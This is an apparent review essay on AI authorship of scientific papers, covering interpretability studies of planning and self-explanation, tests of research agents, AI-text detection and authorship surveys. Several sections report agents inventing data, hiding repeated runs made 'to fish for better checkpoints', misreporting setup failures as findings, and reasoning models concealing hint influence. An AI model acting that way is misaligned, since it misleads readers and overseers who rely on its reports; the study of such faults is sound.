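When writing a rhyming couplet, a model that only picks the next word should start looking for a rhyme when it reaches the last word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team built a substitute network from 30 million components called features, which more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a rhyming sound or a US state. They used the substitute to find which features made a given word more likely. Because it only approximates the model, they then turned those features up or down in the original and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

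Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The rabbit features also strengthened features that are active before comparisons, which helps to explain the words "like a" in the middle of the line. The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases.

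TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasts this result with the view that models are a sophisticated autocomplete. A model produces one token at a time, but its network may still represent later ones, and predicting well seems to require some looking ahead. A comment in the LessWrong thread *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model that answers "An astronomer" must already be predicting a word that begins with a vowel when it chooses "An" over "A".

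Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some plans or because the model does not always make one. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish the successes. Their finding is enough to refute the claim that a next-word predictor cannot plan, but it does not establish how often models plan.

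Whether such a plan is an intention is harder to say. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it and looks for means to do it. The model did some of this when it chose a comparison that would lead to "rabbit". But "habit" was active too, so the model had perhaps not settled on a word, and the plan only had to last for one line. The model also followed an inserted word without resistance, which a conservative might count against intention. This seems weak evidence, because a poet would presumably also write towards a new word if a surgeon secretly replaced the planned one.

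A model should keep a commitment through distractions but drop it for good reasons. A couplet is too short to show either, but research agents work for days. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at quite different scores, and that much more computing does not close the gap. Each run appears to stay near one kind of solution, which he calls an idea basin. To address this, he copies the agent into several parallel runs that keep its files but start with an empty conversation, then continues from the best of them. Over 13 long tasks, this method scored 66 percent better than a single run and 44 percent better than the best of several separate runs, with the same amount of computing.

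So agents do persist. But if clearing the conversation helps this much, some of that persistence is probably a rut, caused by what the conversation happens to contain. Human researchers get into ruts too. We can tell a rut from a commitment by what happens when the evidence goes against the idea.

### Concepts inside the network

An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues bears on whether models have anything that could count as grasping a subject. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", but they also found an intermediate step in which features for Texas became active. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

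Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model produced the answer using largely the same features each time, with separate features tracking the language of the answer. Anthropic reports in a summary of the work that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

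Both results are evidence against the idea that a model handles only strings of words. The model has internal states that play the same role whichever words express them, and changing one of these states changes its conclusions. Neither result answers the grounding argument, since a network could have a well-organized internal concept of Texas that isn't properly connected to Texas itself.

### What research agents do with evidence

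AI agents did badly in the largest test of scientific reasoning so far. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden. One task was to identify unknown ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents, measuring pH and watching for precipitates. Another was to reconstruct a network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

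The agents nearly reached the top score on some of the guided procedural tasks. On the hardest versions of two tasks that required hypotheses (identifying unknown ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra), even the best combination of model and software scored below 60 percent. The team then labelled each step in a sample of runs by type, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, or testing or changing a belief, and linked the steps that depended on one another.

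| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 53% |
| Evidence that the agent gathered and did not use | 68% |
| No change of belief at any point | 71% |
| A belief revised because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These agents had tools that could have given them what Reynolds calls corrective control, but a model still has to take into account what its tools return. The software that prompts the model and calls its tools also made little difference. It accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. Giving an agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run helped on procedural tasks, but on harder tasks it helped only when the researchers supplied nearly the whole solution.

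The percentages are easy to over-interpret, however. Agents ignored evidence most often (82 percent of runs) on procedural tasks, where they did best, and least often (60 percent) on hypothesis-driven tasks. Ignoring a result must therefore often be harmless, as when a program prints a table that nobody needs. An agent whose first guess is right also has no reason to revise it. The main analysis compares the agents with an ideal of scientific method, which working scientists do not always meet, rather than with human scientists doing the same tasks. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling, though it agreed with human labels about 96 percent of the time in a sample of 25 runs. The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, were all more than a year old by December 2026.

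Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process such agents use to reach a result cannot justify it. This claim is as much about knowledge as engineering. An agent that gets the right molecule after ignoring a contradictory spectrum is much like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems for specific kinds of bad practice: Agent Laboratory and the version of The AI Scientist behind the workshop papers described at the start. Because a system might do well on a familiar task by remembering it, they invented a new one. The system sees rows of coloured shapes and must learn a hidden rule, such as that the fourth shape is red and the number of squares is even. For one test they made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and gave them random names. They told the system the best previous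 score on each and asked it to pick four for evaluating its method.

The systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores or simply the first few on the list, with no sign that they favoured datasets that suited their own method. Neither system looked at the test data during training. Both sometimes invented data or used only part of what they had been given, without saying so in the paper. The worst fault was in how they chose which experiments to report. Both scored their experiments with an internal measure that had access to the test results, so they favoured experiments that did well on the test even when they had done poorly in training. A human who did this deliberately would be cheating, but here the bias came from the people who built the scoring, and a system could produce it without any aim to mislead.

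Readers would have trouble noticing these faults. Luo and colleagues had a model look for them in the finished papers, and it judged correctly 51 percent of the time, about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it judged correctly 74 percent of the time.

### Newer models on real research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

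One mistake from that round bears directly on understanding. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful scientist would at least have considered whether the set-up had caused them.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. The sample is small and comes from a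 single organisation, which set the standard itself. Still, these weaknesses resemble those Ríos-García and colleagues found in much older models, so it would be rash to assume they have gone away.

### The proofs of 2026

In the same months, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its model's proof, but the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased. Later in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s.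 It implies that no formula-like procedure with a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix but is far harder to compute.

Nobody had proved these theorems before, so the models cannot have copied the proofs. To find a proof, a system has to identify useful intermediate results and work out how they fit together, often over hundreds of pages. Most people would call a mathematician who did this an expert. The proofs make it very hard to deny that a model has some grasp of mathematical concepts, unless "grasp" means something that no performance could reveal.

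How can models be this good at proofs and still mistake their own errors for findings? Part of the answer is that the mathematical systems are newer or more powerful than the agents in some of the tests. A larger part is probably Lean. Ríos-García and colleagues report two measures of success over repeated attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds and the chance that all of them do. Suppose that an agent succeeds on one try in five and that its tries are independent. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one success is

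1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. In mathematics the first number matters, because the kernel throws away the nine bad proofs. In a laboratory without such a check, someone has to work out which of the ten papers is the good one, and the agent is a poor judge. On their hardest kinds of task, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts.

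The proofs therefore show what a model can find, and the agent studies show how far one can rely on it without a checker. An author has to both find results and be reliable when unchecked. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that philosophers of science could once treat discovery and understanding as a single human practice but may now have to separate them. With the Yang–Mills proof, for example, people could be confident that the theorem was true long before most of them had an argument to read.

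### Explaining oneself

A model can always produce an explanation when asked to justify a text, so a useful test checks whether the explanation is true.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the total at about 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave the model's answer, 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations people had written.

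People often can't explain how they do things either. A cyclist, for example, can seldom say how she keeps her balance. A false account of mental arithmetic is harmless because anyone can check the sum, but it is more worrying when an explanation leaves out the reason for a doubtful answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. A reader would usually have thought that the model had worked the answer out.

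This also complicates the study of research agents, because Ríos-García and colleagues inferred the agents' beliefs from what the agents wrote. An agent's notes might omit a result that influenced it or include one that did not.

Models can report some of their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when the insertion was neither too weak nor too strong. In an experiment closer to the subject of authorship, he put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. If he also inserted the word's concept into the model's earlier processing, as though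 it had been thinking of the word, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

The model seems to consult some record of its earlier states when it says "I meant that". This is more than a conservative would predict, although a sceptic would expect the model to make up a reason, as it did. Nobody could rely on such reports when questioning a paper, because the success rate is only one in five.

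Models doing research can also fail in how they report it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 15 percent of that method's gains after adjustment for its slowness, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working record as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own repeats from its write-up. Both models also barely acknowledged earlier methods that their reasoning showed they had drawn on.

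In this case the stated reasoning was accurate but the paper was misleading. Someone who questioned the agent's conclusions could have found the answer in the logs, which supports Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals demand logs and code for research by AI systems. The case also suggests treating proofs and empirical papers differently. A proof contains its own justification, so it hardly matters whether the model can explain how it arrived at the proof. An empirical paper depends on facts outside the text, such as how many runs there were and why the researcher dropped some of them. An inaccurate account of the work is therefore a serious fault in an empirical paper, and readers need more evidence than the agent's own account.

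### From a capacity to an intention or a duty

Better tools may show that newer models plan whole papers, or that they report their reasons accurately. How much this would settle depends on what conservatives mean by an intention. If they mean a state formed in advance that controls what the system writes, the work on rhymes has already found a small one, and experiments can test for larger ones. If they mean a commitment that other people can hold someone to, no recording of a network could find it. Similarly, a brain scan might one day show that a woman plans to paint her neighbour's house on Saturday, but it could not show that she has promised to, because that depends on what happened between her and the neighbour.

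Tests can show that a system is unfit for a duty. For example, it makes no sense to expect explanations from a system whose explanations are mostly made up. But passing the tests would not impose the duty, just as an accountant who could easily audit the shop next door has no obligation to do so until somebody hires her and she agrees.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists moral responsibility among the things in which human scientists remain superior, along with tacit experimental skill and a sense of which questions are important. But responsibility is not an ability in which machines might catch up, as King's own robot Adam shows. Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, kept its competing hypotheses in explicit logic, chose experiments to discriminate between them and revised their probabilities when the results came in. It was more disciplined about evidence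 than most of the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, but the journal would still have held King responsible for any error in its findings.

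## Studies of whether readers can tell the difference and whom they call the author

Readers of a paper cannot inspect a model's network and seldom see an agent's logs, so they usually have only the text and the byline. If they can recognise a model's prose, they can decide for themselves how far to trust it. Otherwise they depend on what the people in the byline disclose.

### Abstracts in 2023 and conversations in 2026

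Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers began testing whether readers could recognise its writing. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors*, took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write its own abstract for each title. Four members of the team then judged 25 abstracts each, knowing that some came from ChatGPT. They recognised 68 percent of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the real ones. ChatGPT had little more than the titles to go on, so it made up the results, but they were plausible. For example, it gave trials on hypertension far more patients than trials on rare diseases.

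Readers may think poorly of a generated text even when they cannot tell that it was generated. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, another early study, eight experts scored abstracts of 30 biology papers without knowing which ones a ChatGPT-based tool had written from the full text. The tool's abstracts averaged 4.72 out of 10 and the originals 8.09. The gap nearly disappeared when the abstracts followed a fixed format with four subheadings, so a rigid format may hide much of the difference in quality.

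Those chatbots are now several generations old. The best evidence on newer models comes from a version of the conversational test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange short messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. A judge who guesses will mistake the AI system for the person half the time. The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, and the main games lasted up to five minutes.

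GPT-4.5 did best, with judges choosing it over the actual person as the human in 73 percent of games. The researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 56 percent with the same instructions. When the researchers told the models only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and Llama to 38. To check that the judges were paying attention, the team included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, which scored 23 percent. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 in the same role scored 59 percent and ELIZA 17.

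Applying these figures to scientific papers would be a mistake. The judges mostly made small talk, and only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A partner's not knowing something was one of the better reasons for calling it human. GPT-4.5 therefore won partly by hiding its knowledge, which a paper has to show. When it wrote in its ordinary manner, it fooled the students only 28 percent of the time.

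A paper is in some ways easier to fake than a conversation, because the reader cannot ask questions and the conventions of scientific prose already remove most of the writer's personality. In other ways it is harder, because it is thousands of words long and has to get many facts right. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at the task, and this finding probably carries over to papers. Scientists who feel sure that they can recognise AI prose should not rely much on that feeling.

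### Detection software

A detector is usually a neural network trained on examples of human and machine writing. It gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer generated texts but flag more human ones. The detector that Gao and colleagues used flagged 86 percent of ChatGPT's abstracts at its best threshold, along with 6 percent of the real ones.

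Detectors have since improved a great deal. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, recalls that three years earlier they were so unreliable that many people thought detecting AI-generated text might be impossible. The biologist Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, tested a commercial detector called Pangram, which scores overlapping stretches of a paper instead of the whole. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.3 percent, it would flag none of 1,000 such papers only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower.

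To measure how often Pangram missed AI-written text, he removed a section from each of ten human-written papers and had several models rewrite it. Pangram caught every section by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5. It classed only seven of ten abstracts by GPT-5.1 as fully AI-generated, but that model had come out too recently for Pangram's makers to adapt to it fully. Pangram did better on longer sections. The test was also easy because nobody edited the models' text, which a scientist normally would do.

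unslop (2026), the maker of another detector, set its threshold so that the program flags 0.4 percent of papers from 2021 and 2022, and reports that it then catches 85 percent of AI-written academic text. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they help to show what a flag is worth. Suppose that a journal receives 10,000 submissions and that a model wrote 100 of them. A detector with these error rates would flag 85 of the 100, along with about 40 of the 9,900 human papers, so roughly a third of the authors under suspicion would be innocent. The 2023 detector would have flagged 86 generated papers and nearly 600 human ones. If models wrote a third of the submissions, however, about 99 percent of the newer detector's flags would be right. The same software can thus be a good way of estimating how common AI writing is and a poor basis for accusing a particular author.

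### How much of the literature models have helped to write

Estimates for biomedical papers published in 2025 include 12 percent and 77 percent. Both may be right, because they count different things.

The higher figure comes from word counts. Models overuse certain words, most famously "delves". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 such words in nearly 1.2 million open-access papers. For each word, they extended the 2018–2022 trend line to estimate how often it would have appeared without language models. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against an expected 33 percent.

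The excess of 17 points understates how many abstracts a model had worked on, because some of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model helped with, p the word's frequency in unaided human writing, r its frequency in text that a model has worked on, and q the frequency observed. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, and so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r directly, but it cannot be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, here 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues then counted papers containing at least one word from a large set. Nearly every paper a model has worked on will contain one, so r is close to 1 and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate. By this method, they estimated that a model had helped with 77 percent of the papers from 2025 and 89 percent of those from December. In 255-word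 samples, signs of a model's help were about twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections.

Estimates of how many papers were written with the help of language models depend on an assumption about how scientists would write without them, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. The journal editor telescoper, in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026), quotes this warning from a study that puts the share of recent astronomy papers at over half. Scientists who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, which would make the estimates too high, while others avoid words associated with AI, which would make them too low. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some of these words became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept becoming more common.

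Holzwarth and colleagues think that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They also point to surveys of researchers. In one by the publisher Wiley, over 70 percent of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing. The comparison is rough because Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of papers with traces of language models, not the share of researchers who use them, and a paper can show traces when only one of its co-authors used a model. Respondents may also underreport their use.

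The 12 percent comes from Richard She, who ran Pangram on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4 percent of those published in 2025. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had very few such papers, whereas the open-access collection that Holzwarth and colleagues studied draws on a much wider range of journals. The two measures also respond to different degrees of help. A model that corrects a paragraph's grammar may add a marker word or two without making the whole passage read as AI-written. Wang (2026), in *90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance*, quotes the researcher Andrew Gray as saying that current tools cannot distinguish text a model wrote from text it only polished.

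The figures for other fields also depend on what the researchers counted. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses word frequencies too, but its data end in September 2024.

| Source | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Preprints and journal papers, to September 2024 | Text that a model modified | Up to 22% in computer science, up to 9% in mathematics |
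| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, 2025 | Papers with any sign of a model's help | 77% |
| Richard She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with at least one AI-written passage | 12.4% |
| Noichl | Published philosophy, 2026 | Text above a detector's threshold | About 12% |
| unslop | Preprints on arXiv, to July 2026 | Papers above a detector's threshold | About a third |

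Much of this is probably help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that a model assisted with 37 percent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 and 72 percent of papers from elsewhere. A Korean chemist who drafts her own argument and has a model correct the prose is the author on every view discussed so far. The smaller numbers matter more for authorship, as do the few papers that a model seems to have written entirely. He found six such papers among 5,077, and none disclosed any use of generative AI, although the journals required disclosure. An analysis of 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals, reported by Physics World, likewise found that far more researchers use AI for writing than admit it.

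### Machine-written papers in blind review

The AI Scientist's workshop papers, discussed at the start of this report, were tested differently. The people who ran the system prompted it with the workshop's broad theme, the limits of deep learning. They selected the three papers because the ideas suited the workshop, the code ran and worked as intended, and the formatting was correct.

The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6, in about the top 45 percent of submissions. It proposed penalising a neural network for large jumps between its successive internal states, in the hope that the network would get better at combining familiar parts in new ways. The penalty did not help much and sometimes made things worse. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2*, an earlier account of the experiment, that the reviewers liked the paper's clear explanation of the difficulty and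 its negative result, which suited the workshop's aims. They complained that it gave too little reason to expect the method to work.

The system's makers also found that the paper was unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, that its datasets may have overlapped, and that some captions were wrong. The other two papers fell short of the workshop's standard, and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

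Sakana AI, the company behind the system, calls this the "Turing Test" of science, but the name doesn't fit very well because nobody asked the reviewers to identify the AI-generated papers. They knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but their task was to rate the quality of each one. A reviewer could have suspected that a machine wrote the negative result and still given it a 7. The experiment shows that a fully generated paper can meet the standard of a workshop, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers could have identified it.

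The team has since tracked the system's progress with an automated reviewer, a program that scores papers by the guidelines of a leading conference. Yamada and colleagues report that its scores for The AI Scientist's papers rise steadily with newer underlying models and with more computing per paper. The program predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, but unlike them, it errs toward accepting papers. It accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for human reviewers in a comparable experiment. Its scores can still track improvement, but its approval of a given paper means less than a human reviewer's would. This leniency may partly explain why human experts gave FARS's papers much lower scores than FARS's own automated reviewer did.

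### Undetected and good enough

Readers may be unable to tell that a paper was generated, software may be unable to detect it, and reviewers may think it is good enough to publish. Each of these can be true without the others, though people often treat them as the same claim.

Gao and colleagues found that their detector gave similar scores to the abstracts that the reviewers had caught and to those they had missed. So the software could identify many texts that the reviewers had missed, apparently from features they did not use. Conversely, a detector might miss a paper written by a newly released model, while a specialist rejects it because she knows that one of the experiments it cites never took place.

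A paper can also be good enough when everyone knows that a machine wrote it. OpenAI announced that a model had produced its 722 manuscripts, and a mathematician can accept one of the proofs knowing this. Conversely, the reviewers in 2023 took 16 of ChatGPT's 50 abstracts for real, but all 16 were worthless as science because they reported findings from studies that never happened. Likewise, the two AI Scientist papers that missed the workshop's standard may have looked just like the weaker human submissions.

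Editors have reason to care whether a model wrote a paper, but mostly whether the paper is good. telescoper, who edits the Open Journal of Astrophysics, has little objection to competent scientists who use a model to work faster. He is bothered by people who can now quickly produce plausible but wrong papers. A perfect detector of AI-generated text would not separate these groups. It would not settle who the author is either, though some philosophers think that indistinguishable text bears on that question, as the next section discusses.

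### Whom readers call the author

When people know that a machine produced a text, they disagree about who its author is. Henrickson and Leppänen's *Revisiting computer authorship* (2026) compares two rounds of the same online survey, taken by some 500 people in the winter of 2017–18 and 200 in 2024–25, before and after language models became widely known. Everyone read a 243-word news story about Finnish local elections with the byline "Valtteri" and said who its author was. They answered again after learning that Valtteri was a bot and that someone called John Smith had translated the party names, again after learning that a research team named Immersive Automation had developed the bot, and a final time after learning that various organisations had funded the team.

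At the start, half of the first group and 55 percent of the second named Valtteri as the author, and many of them may have thought Valtteri was a person. The table shows their answers once they had all the information.

| Final answer | 2017–18 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Valtteri, the bot | 35.8% | 34.5% |
| It is not possible to assign authorship | 28.6% | 38.0% |
| The research team | 18.0% | 8.0% |
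| The translator | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| The funders | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.4% | 15.5% |

About a third of respondents called the bot the author in both surveys, so the arrival of ChatGPT does not seem to have made people more willing to do so. The bigger change was that fewer people named the developers and more thought nobody could be named. To explain why developers are not authors, respondents said that a pen manufacturer is not the author of what people write with its pens, and that parents do not become authors when their children write essays. The Amsterdam philosophers gave a similar reason for denying that OpenAI is responsible for the content of ChatGPT's texts.

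The survey has limits. Henrickson and Leppänen recruited people through social media and academic mailing lists, and 84 percent of the second group had a master's degree or a doctorate. The survey's title also told people that the text was computer-generated. More importantly, both groups judged the same dry election report, written by a bot that predates ChatGPT. The survey measured how views of that bot changed, and people might answer differently about an agent that designed an experiment and wrote it up.

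Respondents were not asked about scientific papers, but they were asked whether they would have answered differently about other kinds of text. In 2024–25 just under a fifth said they would have for an opinion piece, a short story or a poem. Some cared most about opinion pieces, because they thought somebody has to be accountable for an opinion. Others cared more about stories and poems, which they thought require self-awareness and intention. Philosophers are also divided over responsibility and intention.

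### Credit and blame

Other experiments test how people judge someone who publishes a text that a model wrote. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone who publishes a model's good text with little effort of her own deserves less credit than if she had written it, but can deserve full blame for a harmful one.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues later tested whether ordinary people agree, in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024). About 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore judged a person who had produced a helpful or a harmful text. The person had worked alone, with an ordinary language model, or with a model personalised by further training on the person's own earlier writing. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than of the ordinary one. The kind of model made no significant difference to blame,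 with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for a harmful text written with either model than for one written alone.

Most of these participants seem to give credit according to how much a person contributed to the text, but to blame whoever released it. Similarly, someone who appropriates a text takes responsibility for it but earns no praise for composing it.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used a model to produce personal texts. The participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the results, but they mostly did not publicly declare the AI as an author either. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs. If scientists behave the same way, a byline that lists only people is poor evidence that those people think they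 wrote the paper.

Whether help comes from a person or an AI seems to affect the helper's credit more than the author's. When 602 people judged the authorship of a novelist who had received a low, medium or high degree of assistance, their judgments depended on the amount of help and not on whether a human or an AI gave it. This fits the argument about Smith and Jones, the two professors whose drafts came from a postdoc and a language model. But when 155 knowledge workers assessed contributions to shared work, they gave an AI less credit than a human partner for the same contribution. Together, the results suggest that an author loses as much credit by relying on a model as by relying on a colleague, while the model receives less than the colleague would, so some of the credit may go to no one.

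### What opinion can settle

Opinions are good evidence about the meaning of the word "author", since a word means what competent speakers use it to mean. The first premise of the conservative argument is that an author must have intentions, beliefs and the capacity for responsibility. If people were convinced that a bot had none of these, still called it the author and meant it literally, that would count against the premise, at least as an account of ordinary usage.

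The Valtteri survey does not quite show this. Some people who named the bot may have thought that authorship does not require intentions. Others may have thought that the bot had intentions, or may only have meant that it produced the words. Separating these possibilities would require asking the same people whether the bot meant anything by its text and whether it could be to blame for a mistake.

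Even a clear result about whom readers call the author would be limited evidence of who qualifies as one in science, where authorship is partly a formal role. Most people would probably call someone who drafted a whole paper its author, but the ICMJE criteria require more than drafting.

Opinion is much weaker evidence for the conservatives' second premise, that present systems lack intentions. If a survey found that most people call whales fish, we would learn how they use the word "fish" but not whether whales have gills. The judges who took GPT-4.5 for a person were also wrong, however sure they felt.

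A 2023 survey that Henrickson and Leppänen cite found researchers in the field evenly split on whether language models could be said to understand language. Expert opinion might count for more, because experts may know something about how the systems work, but an even split gives an outsider no reason to favor either answer.

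## Whether indistinguishable text would make its producer an author

Van Woudenberg and colleagues begin their paper with a student called Alice, who hands in a final essay that she is proud of. Her teacher gives it an A+, calls it amazing and says she has learned something important from it. She then discovers that ChatGPT produced the whole essay. Taking back the praise seems arbitrary because the text is the same, but the praise was partly for somebody's insight and care, and it is now hard to say whose.

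One response is to praise ChatGPT and call it an author. Some people argue that equally good texts should earn their makers the same title, whatever the makers are. Others infer from the writing that ChatGPT has a mind like those that usually produce such writing. A more practical argument is that journals cannot enforce a rule about who can be an author if they cannot tell generated text from human text.

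### Judging the essay and judging Alice

Before the teacher learned that ChatGPT had produced the text, she judged that Alice was the author of an excellent essay. If that judgment depended only on the words, she should now say the same of ChatGPT.

But the teacher made several judgments at once. She judged that the argument works, the prose is clear and the essay does what the assignment asked. These judgments are about the text, and the discovery gives her no reason to withdraw them. She also judged Alice to be talented and careful, and she no longer has grounds for that. She must withdraw the A+ too, because a mark certifies what a student can do. Similarly, a chess game may be brilliant even though one player got her moves from a computer, but the organisers will still take back her prize.

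The quality of a text also does not determine its author when only people are involved. If Alice had copied a published article, her essay would be exactly as good as the original, but she would not be its author.

The Amsterdam philosophers go further and claim that when ChatGPT is the source, we cannot make sense of our usual ways of evaluating texts without error, confusion or serious revision. This seems too strong. They also allow that a reader can call a generated text superficial or nuanced, so only the judgments about a person need revising.

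They mention a version of moderatism on which being an author only requires performing certain functions, such as generating text that is coherent, novel and right for its context. On this view the quality of the essay supports treating ChatGPT as an author, because a reader can find coherence and novelty in the text itself. But authors also explain a text when someone asks what it means, and correct it when it is wrong. A functional account that leaves out these tasks describes a writer in Habgood-Coote's sense rather than an author in the journals' sense.

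The teacher might tell Alice, "You weren't the author of the essay, ChatGPT was." Liberals point out that this has the same form as "You weren't the author of the essay, your tutor was", which can be literally true. Conservatives reply that "ChatGPT was" means only that ChatGPT produced the essay. The Amsterdam philosophers add that the teacher is annoyed because the essay isn't Alice's work, not because ChatGPT authored something. She would have as much reason to be annoyed if a machine had spontaneously printed a readable essay and Alice had handed it in.

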